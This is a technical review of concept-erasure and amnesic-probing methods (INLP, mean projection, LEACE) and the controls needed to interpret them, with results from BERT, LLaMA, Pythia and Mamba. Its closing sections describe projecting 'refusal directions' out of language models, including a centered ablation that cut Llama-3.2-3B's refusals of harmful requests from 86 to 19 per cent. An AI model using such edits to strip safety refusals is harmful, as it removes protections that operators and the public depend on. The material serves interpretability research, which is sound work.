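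Dobrzeniecka and colleagues report that mean projection for coarse part of speech raised the rank of the non-masked representations by 17, from a measured 739. No projection can raise a matrix's rank, so their suggestion that it removed some noise cannot explain the increase. For both masked and non-masked representations, the ranks after mean projection are 727, 723 and 756, which is exactly 768 minus the 41, 45 and 12 directions removed. (In exact arithmetic one direction per property is redundant, but rounding error is enough to make it count.) BERT's representations therefore almost certainly fill all 768 dimensions, and the count before the edit was too low, probably because NumPy, the software library they used, treats singular values that are very small relative to the largest one as zero. With a starting rank of 768, INLP removed about 658 dimensions for dependency labels and 646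 for fine part of speech.

Ravfogel and colleagues proved that INLP classifiers from different rounds are orthogonal, so the overlap should come from classifiers trained in the same round. For dependency labels, INLP ran 19 rounds with 41 classifiers each and removed about 35 new dimensions per round.

The appendix also gives the average cosine between each representation before and after the edit. An orthogonal projection that keeps a share s of a vector's squared length has a cosine of √s with the original. INLP's cosines were 0.31 and 0.37, so about 10 and 14 per cent of the squared length survived. The random arms had cosines of −0.04 and 0.05, so almost none of it survived there.

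Earlier results indicate that a random edit of equal rank would have done less harm than INLP. In the masked setting, INLP removed about 433 dimensions for dependency labels and 448 for fine part of speech, leaving accuracies of 16.96 and 13.94 per cent. Elazar and colleagues removed more directions than that at random, 675, and accuracy was still 24.69 per cent. In the non-masked setting, they measured 56.47 per cent after removing 585 random directions and 12.31 after removing 738. Linear interpolation gives about 35 and 39 per cent for random edits as large as INLP's, whereas INLP left 8.74 and 14.60.

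INLP therefore failed the random control because the comparison was unequal, and it would very probably have passed at equal rank. The failure is not good evidence that INLP removes too much, but Dobrzeniecka and colleagues are right that it does. INLP removed about 650 dimensions when 40 or 44 would have been enough. With gold labels and retraining, it recovered to only 87.06 and 92.23 per cent, while the other methods reached at least 96.58 per cent with the same labels.

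### An easy test for small edits

The random control was much easier to pass for mean projection and LEACE. Removing between 12 and 45 random directions left non-masked accuracy between 93.71 and 94.05 per cent, so almost any edit that noticeably lowers accuracy would pass. *Interventional Probing in High Dimensions* raises this problem for properties with few classes, where removing a small number of random directions consistently had no effect on performance.

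Mean projection also removed more than the random arms did. Its cosines of 0.83, 0.80 and 0.91 correspond to a loss of about 31, 36 and 17 per cent of the squared length, while the random arms removed about 5, 6 and 2 per cent. Shuffled labels would give a control that better matches the shape of the data. They are also easier to use here than with INLP, because mean projection doesn't need a stopping rule based on a classifier's accuracy.

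Accuracy by word class gives some evidence that the smaller edits remove the information they are meant to remove. After the removal of coarse part of speech, accuracy on determiners fell by 79 points with INLP and by 68 with each of the other methods. INLP also lowered accuracy by 16 points on nouns, 22 on adpositions (mostly prepositions) and 44 on particles. Mean projection lowered it by 5 points on nouns and not at all on the other two, and LEACE didn't lower it on any of the three. The smaller edits thus mainly affected function words such as "the" and "and", where knowing the part of speech narrows the choice of word most. But the samples seem to be tiny, since the published percentages are consistent with 34 determiners and 5 conjunctions.

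Comparing mean projection with LEACE reveals more than either random arm does. Erasing dependency labels lowered performance by 14.6 points with mean projection and 7.3 with LEACE, although both deleted the same linear information. Half of the first drop therefore comes from how mean projection edits the representations. LEACE also caused smaller drops for coarse part of speech (3.9 points versus 7.3) and fine part of speech (23.2 versus 28.7). One difference between the methods is that LEACE preserves the overall mean, while mean projection deletes the part of it that lies along the removed directions.

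### Recovery with gold labels

With gold labels and retraining, mean projection and LEACE reached 96.58 to 96.83 per cent in the non-masked setting, above BERT's original 94.12. As in the original study, labels and retraining also raise the ceiling, to roughly 97 or 98 per cent, so both methods come within about 1.5 points of full recovery. Dobrzeniecka and colleagues did not measure this ceiling themselves.

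The near-identical scores of the two methods don't confirm each other, because a retrained output step can reach the same accuracy after either edit. The control therefore can't detect the difference that lowered accuracy by 7 points in the frozen model. The scores also barely depend on whether the labels distinguish 12 classes or 45, which suggests that most of the recovery comes from retraining on the hundreds of remaining dimensions. Retraining without the labels would test this.

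The published gains from adding the labels are far too large for all three methods because they are measured from the accuracies after the change to the output step, which were between 0.11 and 5.92 per cent. Dobrzeniecka and colleagues disclose this change in a footnote. For dependency labels after mean projection, they report a gain of 95.51 points (the subtraction gives 96.51). Measured from the main experiment's 79.49 per cent, the gain is 17.3 points, which still combines the effects of labels and retraining.

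### Erasing part of speech at every layer

LEACE's edits are small enough that it can erase a property throughout a network. In a test on single layers of BERT, *LEACE* removed 18 part-of-speech tags by lowering the rank by 17. Twenty rounds of INLP removed 360 directions, and a classifier still scored above the majority rate. The two methods also led to different conclusions about where BERT uses part of speech, with the largest drop at layer 11 for LEACE and layer 6 for INLP.

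Concept scrubbing applies LEACE to the input of every layer in turn. It fits an eraser at the first layer, edits the representations, runs them through that layer, and fits the next eraser on the output. Each edit changes the input to later layers, so erasers fitted on the unedited model might miss some of the information.

*LEACE* reports this experiment on seven language models from the LLaMA and Pythia families. An automatic tagger supplied the part-of-speech labels. Fitting used about 4.2 million tokens, and testing used another 4.2 million. The random control projected out a random subspace of the same rank at every layer, with a new subspace for each batch of text. Another condition used SAL (spectral attribute removal), an orthogonal projection that removes the same directions as LEACE when both use the same data. With two classes, SAL is identical to mean projection. The loss is in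 bits per byte of text, and lower is better.

| Model | No edit | Random removal | LEACE | SAL | Word frequencies only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B | 0.69 | 0.69 | 1.73 | 3.24 | 2.90 |
| LLaMA 13B | 0.66 | 0.66 | 1.84 | 3.26 | 2.90 |
| LLaMA 30B | 0.62 | 0.62 | 1.96 | 3.16 | 2.90 |
| Pythia 160M | 0.90 | 0.99 | 2.79 | 3.53 | 2.66 |
| Pythia 1.4B | 0.70 | 0.72 | 2.25 | 3.44 | 2.66 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 0.64 | 0.66 | 3.57 | 4.17 | 2.66 |
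| Pythia 12B | 0.62 | 0.63 | 3.20 | 4.69 | 2.66 |

The last column is a baseline that predicts each token from its overall frequency alone. *LEACE* cites the gap between the random and LEACE columns as strong evidence that language models rely heavily on linearly encoded part-of-speech information.

LEACE does much more harm than random removal, but the size of the gap is hard to interpret. After LEACE, three of the four Pythia models did worse than the frequency baseline. Losing part of speech can't explain that by itself, because a model without it could still use word frequencies. Some of the harm must come from giving frozen layers inputs unlike any in their training. The random control doesn't measure this harm well, because it matches only the rank of the removal, and removing a few random directions out of thousands does little damage.

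The SAL column supports the same doubt. *LEACE* concludes that an experiment with SAL alone would have overestimated how much the models depend on part of speech. The figures for LEACE may also be overestimates, though smaller ones. LEACE makes the smallest edit in squared distance, but that may not be the edit that disturbs later layers least.

Unlike an orthogonal projection, LEACE can lengthen a vector, which can make it less stable. In the two-coordinate example, LEACE turns the point (1, 0) into (1, 1). During early scrubbing experiments, the vectors at some layers grew without limit, and the models stopped producing valid numbers. The fix was to blend LEACE with the orthogonal projection wherever LEACE would increase the total variance. The blend still gives all classes the same mean.

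### Outliers, and controls every time

Dobrzeniecka and colleagues recommend running the control tests in every amnesic probing experiment, even with the more precise methods, because mean projection is sensitive to outliers. Suppose every noun lies at (0, 0), while 99 of 100 verbs lie at (2, 0) and one lies at (2, 200). The verbs' mean is (2, 2), so mean projection removes the diagonal direction (1, 1) instead of the first coordinate. The 99 ordinary verbs move to (1, −1), where they are still easy to tell from nouns, and the edit has needlessly mixed the second coordinate with the first.

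The advice is sound, but the random and gold-label controls could both miss this failure. The edit may do more harm than a random one, and accuracy may recover once the model has the labels, even though most verbs are still recognisable. A refitted probe checks for the failure directly, provided that the probe's training is not sensitive to outliers.

LEACE has the same weakness, since it removes the same mean differences. Dobrzeniecka and colleagues recommend starting with mean projection, which is faster, and adding LEACE if the controls reveal a problem. Running both from the start would be better, because comparing their results shows how much of a drop depends on the form of the edit.

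If outliers are the problem, Dobrzeniecka and colleagues suggest finding and removing them before computing the means. *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* proposes replacing each mean with a Tukey median, a point chosen so that any line or plane through it leaves as many data points as possible on both sides. In the example, the verbs' Tukey median is (2, 0), and projecting out the difference removes the first coordinate, as it should. But computing an exact Tukey median in hundreds of dimensions takes a great deal of computation, and the paper recommends the ordinary mean in practice.

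## What does it mean when a removal changes nothing?

After Elazar and colleagues erased phrase boundaries from BERT's final layer, its word predictions stayed about as accurate as before. The simplest explanation is that BERT doesn't use phrase boundaries there. INLP may also have removed one copy of the information while BERT used another. When the edit comes earlier in a network, later layers may rebuild what it removed. It's also possible that the experiment can't detect the effect.

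A removal can seem to change nothing because the test set is too small to detect its effect. Suppose that, out of 1,000 test words, a removal turns 50 right answers into wrong ones and 40 wrong answers into right ones. Accuracy falls by 1 percentage point, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from a fall of 2.9 points to a rise of 0.9. An experimenter might report this as "no change", although the data are compatible with a loss of nearly 3 points.

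A removal may change nothing because the edit itself failed, and more data won't fix that. A positive control tests for this by applying the same procedure to a property that the network certainly uses. If performance doesn't fall, an unchanged score after removing any other property is very little evidence that the network doesn't use it.

### Erasing the answer itself

*Interventional Probing in High Dimensions* ran such a test on natural language inference, using pairs of sentences that differ in one noun phrase. For example, "a poodle is asleep" implies "a dog is asleep", but "no poodle is asleep" doesn't imply "no dog is asleep". Only two features determine whether the first sentence implies the second. One is whether the new noun is more general than the original, more specific or unrelated. The other is the monotonicity of the context, which determines whether a more general noun (as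 after "a") or a more specific one (as after "no") keeps the sentence true.

The paper tested five inference models based on BERT or RoBERTa, a later model of similar design. Some had extra training, for example on HELP, a dataset built to test this kind of reasoning. The paper used INLP to edit the single representation that each model's final classifier takes as input. The edits erased the noun relation, the monotonicity, the combination of the two and, as a sanity check, the correct answer.

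| Model | Accuracy before (%) | Relation erased (change in points) | Monotonicity erased | Combination erased | Answer erased |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa with HELP | 80 | +0.06 | −0.09 | +0.32 | −1.57 |
| RoBERTa, double fine-tuning | 80 | +0.11 | 0 | −1.67 | −16.53 |
| RoBERTa | 57 | +8.99 | −0.43 | −2.27 | +0.10 |
| BERT with HELP | 46 | +0.28 | −2.35 | +13.68 | 0 |
| BERT | 49–51 | +1.05 | −6.25 | +7.45 | 0 |

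The first two models are the informative ones because they do the task well. Seven of their eight erasures changed accuracy by less than 2 points. By the usual reasoning of amnesic probing, this would mean that neither model uses either of the features that determine the answer, and that one of them hardly uses the answer itself.

The zeros for the two BERT models, by contrast, don't test anything, because INLP evidently found almost nothing to remove. Before the edit, a probe could predict the correct answer only 47 per cent of the time for one model and 42 per cent for the other, and the edit changed these scores by less than half a point.

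In the RoBERTa model with HELP, INLP lowered the accuracy of a refitted linear probe for the answer from 78.1 to 40.6 per cent, but the model still answered correctly 78 per cent of the time. Its classifier used only the edited representation, so that representation must still have contained the information in a form that the probe did not detect.

The paper discounts nonlinear information because the final classification layer is linear. But if the answer were computed linearly from this representation, a linear probe with similar weights should also have scored close to 78 per cent. The standard RoBERTa classifier has a nonlinear hidden layer between this representation and the answer, and that layer can probably use information that the linear probe couldn't.

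The paper's explanation is that the features have only two or three values, so INLP removes few of the representation's many dimensions, and the rest may hold the same information. Redundancy is plausible, but the small number of directions can't be the whole explanation, because LEACE lowered BERT's word-prediction accuracy by 3.9 points when it removed only 12 directions for coarse part of speech. The effect depends on whether the edit removes the information that the next layer uses.

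The paper also reports results for the reverse edit, called mnestic probing, which keeps only the part of the representation along INLP's directions, QQᵀh, instead of deleting it. Accuracy rose quickly with the number of directions kept for the answer or for the combination of features, and almost as quickly for the noun relation. For monotonicity, it rose little faster than with random directions. The reverse edit can show that a few directions are enough for the task, but not that the model needs them. It also requires comparisons with many random sets of directions, because as few as three random directions sometimes restored the model's original accuracy.

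*Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) uses positive controls for a similar purpose. It tested whether removing sparse-autoencoder latents that are unusually active before a particular token made that token harder to predict than others. Removal had this effect for 45 per cent of the latents and 0.5 per cent of equally active control latents. The other 55 per cent may have no such effect, or the test may have missed it. To estimate how many it missed, researchers need to know how often the test detects effects that are certainly present.

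### One direction is rarely enough

A common shortcut is to train one probe, project out its direction and see whether the network still performs its task. Jiang (2026), in *Refit the Probe*, tested whether this removes the information at all. The study used small networks with four layers and 128-dimensional representations, trained on three tasks:

- Parity: after each digit of a binary string, say whether the number of ones so far is odd or even.
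- S₃: keep track of the order of three objects as a sequence of instructions rearranges them. There are six possible orders.
- Dyck-2: read a string with two types of bracket and report how many brackets are open, from 0 to 10.

Jiang trained a Transformer (the design behind BERT), two recurrent networks (LSTM and GRU), and Mamba and Mamba-2, which carry information forward in a running state. Jiang did four training runs for each of the 15 combinations of task and network, and measured damage as a relative drop, where 0 per cent means no loss and 100 per cent means the network does no better than chance.

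Removing one probe direction reduced the networks' performance by close to a third on brackets, but by at most 4.9 per cent on parity and S₃. (An appendix gives much larger drops for parity, 19 per cent in Mamba and 32 per cent in the Transformer, so the size of this contrast is uncertain.) The usual interpretation would be that the networks need the bracket count but not the parity.

Refitting the probe undermines both conclusions. In 58 of 60 runs, the new probe's score, adjusted for chance, was within 0.02 of the original. Removing all the directions of a multi-class probe didn't prevent recovery either. Jiang explains this with an example in which a network stores a property y twice, as h = (y, y). If the probe uses the first coordinate, the edit leaves (0, y), and a new probe can read y from the second. The edit breaks the network only if it reads the first coordinate, but y is still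 available either way.

Jiang then ran INLP with a limit of 100 directions. Some of the results are below.

| Task and network | Directions removed | Refitted probe afterwards (chance) | Relative drop (%) | Drop with random directions (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parity, Mamba-2 | 66 | 0.517 (0.5) | 97.2 | 0.0 |
| Parity, Mamba | 72 | 0.512 (0.5) | 46.4 | 0.0 |
| Parity, LSTM | 100 | 0.859 (0.5) | 96.5 | 0.0 |
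| S₃, Mamba-2 | 77 | 0.184 (0.167) | 98.1 | 2.1 |
| Dyck-2, Transformer | 100 | 0.314 (0.091) | 93.2 | 58.6 |

On parity and S₃, nine of the ten networks lost between 78 and 98 per cent, compared with less than 4 per cent when random directions were removed. The small effects of removing a single direction were therefore misleading. On brackets, removing any 100 of the 128 dimensions is destructive, so a fairer comparison removes fewer. With 32 directions removed, the Transformer lost 83 per cent, compared with 4 per cent for random directions.

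Jiang concludes that the networks rely on the representations the probes can read. That is likely, but the evidence is weaker by Jiang's own criterion than it appears from the table. In 12 of the 15 combinations, at least one run reached the limit before the probe fell to chance. In the LSTM trained on parity, the refitted probe was still right 86 per cent of the time, so the collapse in performance doesn't show what would happen without the information. The clearest evidence comes from Mamba-2 on parity and S₃, where the erasure was complete and the random control had almost no effect.

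The number of directions also reflects INLP more than the networks. Parity has two values, so mean projection or LEACE would need to remove only one direction, which would give a much cleaner test. In Jiang's example, the class means differ along (1, 1), and projecting that direction out turns (y, y) into (0, 0) in one step.

In one parity run with Mamba, the removal left performance unchanged because the information was still there and the probe had missed it, as in the RoBERTa model. INLP removed 23 directions from the last layer, after which the refitted probe scored 0.514 and the network performed as well as before. Only a normalisation step and the output layer follow this layer, so the edited representation must still have contained parity for the network to output it correctly.

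Jiang repeated the test on two pretrained models with 768-dimensional representations, Pythia-160M and Mamba-130M, after fine-tuning them on parity. With up to 256 directions removed, Pythia lost 71 per cent and Mamba lost 89 per cent, compared with 2.4 and 1.3 per cent for random directions. Only 4 of 16 runs across both models and the parity and bracket tasks fell to chance.

### Checks before interpreting an unchanged score

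Jiang's procedure comes down to these steps:

1. Make sure that the probe and the edit use the same vectors. In Mamba, the software returns each block's output separately from the running total of earlier blocks, so it is easy to train the probe on one quantity and edit another.
2. Refit the probe after the edit, before interpreting any change in performance.
3. If the new probe succeeds, keep removing directions until it fails, and report what it still recovers if it never does.
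4. Compare the result with random directions, removing the same number in every network.
5. When reporting results layer by layer, state which property the probes were predicting, because the pattern depends on it.

Removing a direction can also produce a false null result if the direction carries little variance. Researchers often rescale each coordinate to a standard deviation of 1 before training a probe, then convert the probe's direction back by dividing each weight by the original standard deviation. A coordinate that barely varies can then dominate the direction, so removing the direction changes little. In the pretrained Mamba model, the parity direction carried no more variance than a random one, and removing it lowered performance by only 0.02 per cent. Jiang disregards single-direction results when the direction carries less than three times the variance of a random one.

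The choice of layer also matters. Researchers often edit the layer where the probe is most accurate, but the network may be more sensitive to edits at another layer. In Mamba-130M fine-tuned on brackets, the probe was most accurate at layer 23, at 99 per cent, but removing its direction reduced performance by only 0.7 per cent there, compared with 46 per cent at layer 19.

### Detecting and steering without suppressing

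Projecting out a direction can leave a model's refusals in place even when the direction separates refusals from ordinary answers very well and adding or subtracting it (steering) changes how often the model refuses. Steering shows that a large enough push along the direction changes the behaviour, but it doesn't show that the model normally relies on that direction.

A small, independent experiment from April 2026 tested the removal of refusal and sycophancy directions in several language models. It compared directions computed from the difference between class means with directions from logistic regression, in four combinations of model and behaviour. Each method suppressed the behaviour in only two of the four. In Gemma-2, removing the mean-difference direction raised the refusal rate by 3 percentage points. Removing a version of that direction corrected for the strongest source of variation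 within each class lowered the rate by 17 points.

The proposed explanation is that class means reflect both the behaviour and whatever else differs between the two sets of prompts, such as formality. Suppose a model decides whether to refuse from h₁ alone, while h₂ measures formality. If (h₁, h₂) averages (1, 3) for the prompts it refuses and (0, 0) for the others, the mean difference points mostly along formality. Projecting it out turns h₁ into 0.9h₁ − 0.3h₂. An informal prompt at (1, 0) keeps 90 per cent of its refusal signal, so the model will probably still refuse.

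This explanation can't fully account for a null result on prompts like those used to find the direction, because on those prompts the edit moves both class averages to (0, 0), which removes the average refusal signal too. It works better when the test prompts have a different mix of formality, or when the model uses more than class averages. With so few models and behaviours, the experiment can show that the problem exists but not how common it is.

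### Later layers can rebuild the property

Even a complete linear erasure may not last if it is made early in the network. Elazar and colleagues removed a property from one layer of BERT, let the remaining layers process the edited representations, and trained a new probe on each later layer. They used only the four properties that INLP could erase without removing too many dimensions.

In the non-masked setting, coarse part of speech largely came back in later layers after it was removed. Probes on those layers scored only 5.72 to 12.69 points below their usual accuracy when the removal was at any of the first seven layers, but 16.57 to 46.39 points below it when the removal was in the later part of the network. Part of this difference may arise because later removals leave fewer layers to rebuild the information, with only one left after a removal at layer 11.

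BERT can recover the property in at least two ways. A later layer can turn the nonlinear information that INLP leaves behind into a linear form. For example, if the representation still identifies the word "dog", a later layer can recompute that it is a noun. Attention can also bring in information from neighbouring words.

An unchanged prediction after an edit to layer 3 therefore shows, at most, that BERT doesn't need the linear copy of part of speech in that layer. BERT may still use part of speech to make its predictions. Training probes on the later layers as well helps to test this. If the probes fail and performance is unchanged, there is stronger evidence that BERT doesn't use the property. If they succeed, the experimenter has to erase it from the later layers too, which risks removing more unrelated information.

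Removed information isn't always recovered, though. In the masked setting, the pattern was reversed, with part of speech harder to recover after removal from the lower layers. After removal from layer 2, probes on later layers scored only 32.7 to 42.1 per cent, not far above the 31.8 per cent for always guessing the most common class. Elazar and colleagues do not establish why.

Removing a component instead of a property raises a related problem, often called self-repair, in which other components seem to compensate for the loss. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) argues that much of this compensation isn't a response to damage. Suppose one neuron raises the score of the right answer by 4, and a later neuron always cancels half of whatever the first one adds. Removing the first neuron also removes that reduction, so the score falls by 2, not 4.

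To test this, they gradually changed the signal in one or two important neurons instead of deleting it, in four models that judged whether statements were true. Of 81 later neurons and other components, 68 responded roughly in proportion to the change, 52 of them by opposing the signal. They had chosen these components for their links to words such as "true" and "false", so the proportions may differ elsewhere. A small drop can thus hide a large direct contribution, although 2 is still the correct measure of how much the intact network loses. *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026) reports that compensation in a vision model also depends on what the removed block computed, not just on the size of the disturbance.

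### When the geometry hides or exaggerates an effect

Later layers can't rebuild anything after an edit to the last one, but the geometry of that layer can still make the results misleading. Dang and Ngo (2026) studied the removal of refusal directions from the last layer of eight language models in *Centered Ablation*. Representations in that layer share a large common part m, so each one is h = m + r, where r varies from text to text. Projecting out a unit vector u subtracts (m·u + r·u)u. If u overlaps with m, the term m·u shifts the representation of every text, including texts unrelated to refusal. The overlap also leaves less of u's fixed length for separating the two classes.

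In Llama-3.2-3B, the average cosine between the representation and the refusal direction was 0.32 for harmful requests and −0.28 for harmless ones, so the edit was almost as strong on harmless text as on its targets. When Dang and Ngo removed the common part from the direction, the cosines became 0.58 and 0.00. After the edit with the original direction, 86 per cent of answers to harmful requests still opened with a refusal, compared with 19 per cent with the corrected direction. Someone who tested only the original direction might have concluded that refusal barely depends on any single direction in this layer.

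The same overlap can make an edit look more powerful than it is. In Gemma-2-9B, the original edit turned half of the outputs into meaningless repetition, compared with 1 per cent for the corrected edit. Of two automatic judges, one rated 1.7 per cent of the repetitive outputs harmful and the other 98.3 per cent, so the choice of judge alone could make an edit that broke the model look like either a null result or a dramatic success.

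With the corrected direction, Gemma no longer opened with a refusal, but it still deflected the request in 116 of 240 answers. A test of only the first word would have counted these answers as successful removals. The correction made a large difference to refusal in only two of the eight models, and the exact account of its effect applies only to the last layer.
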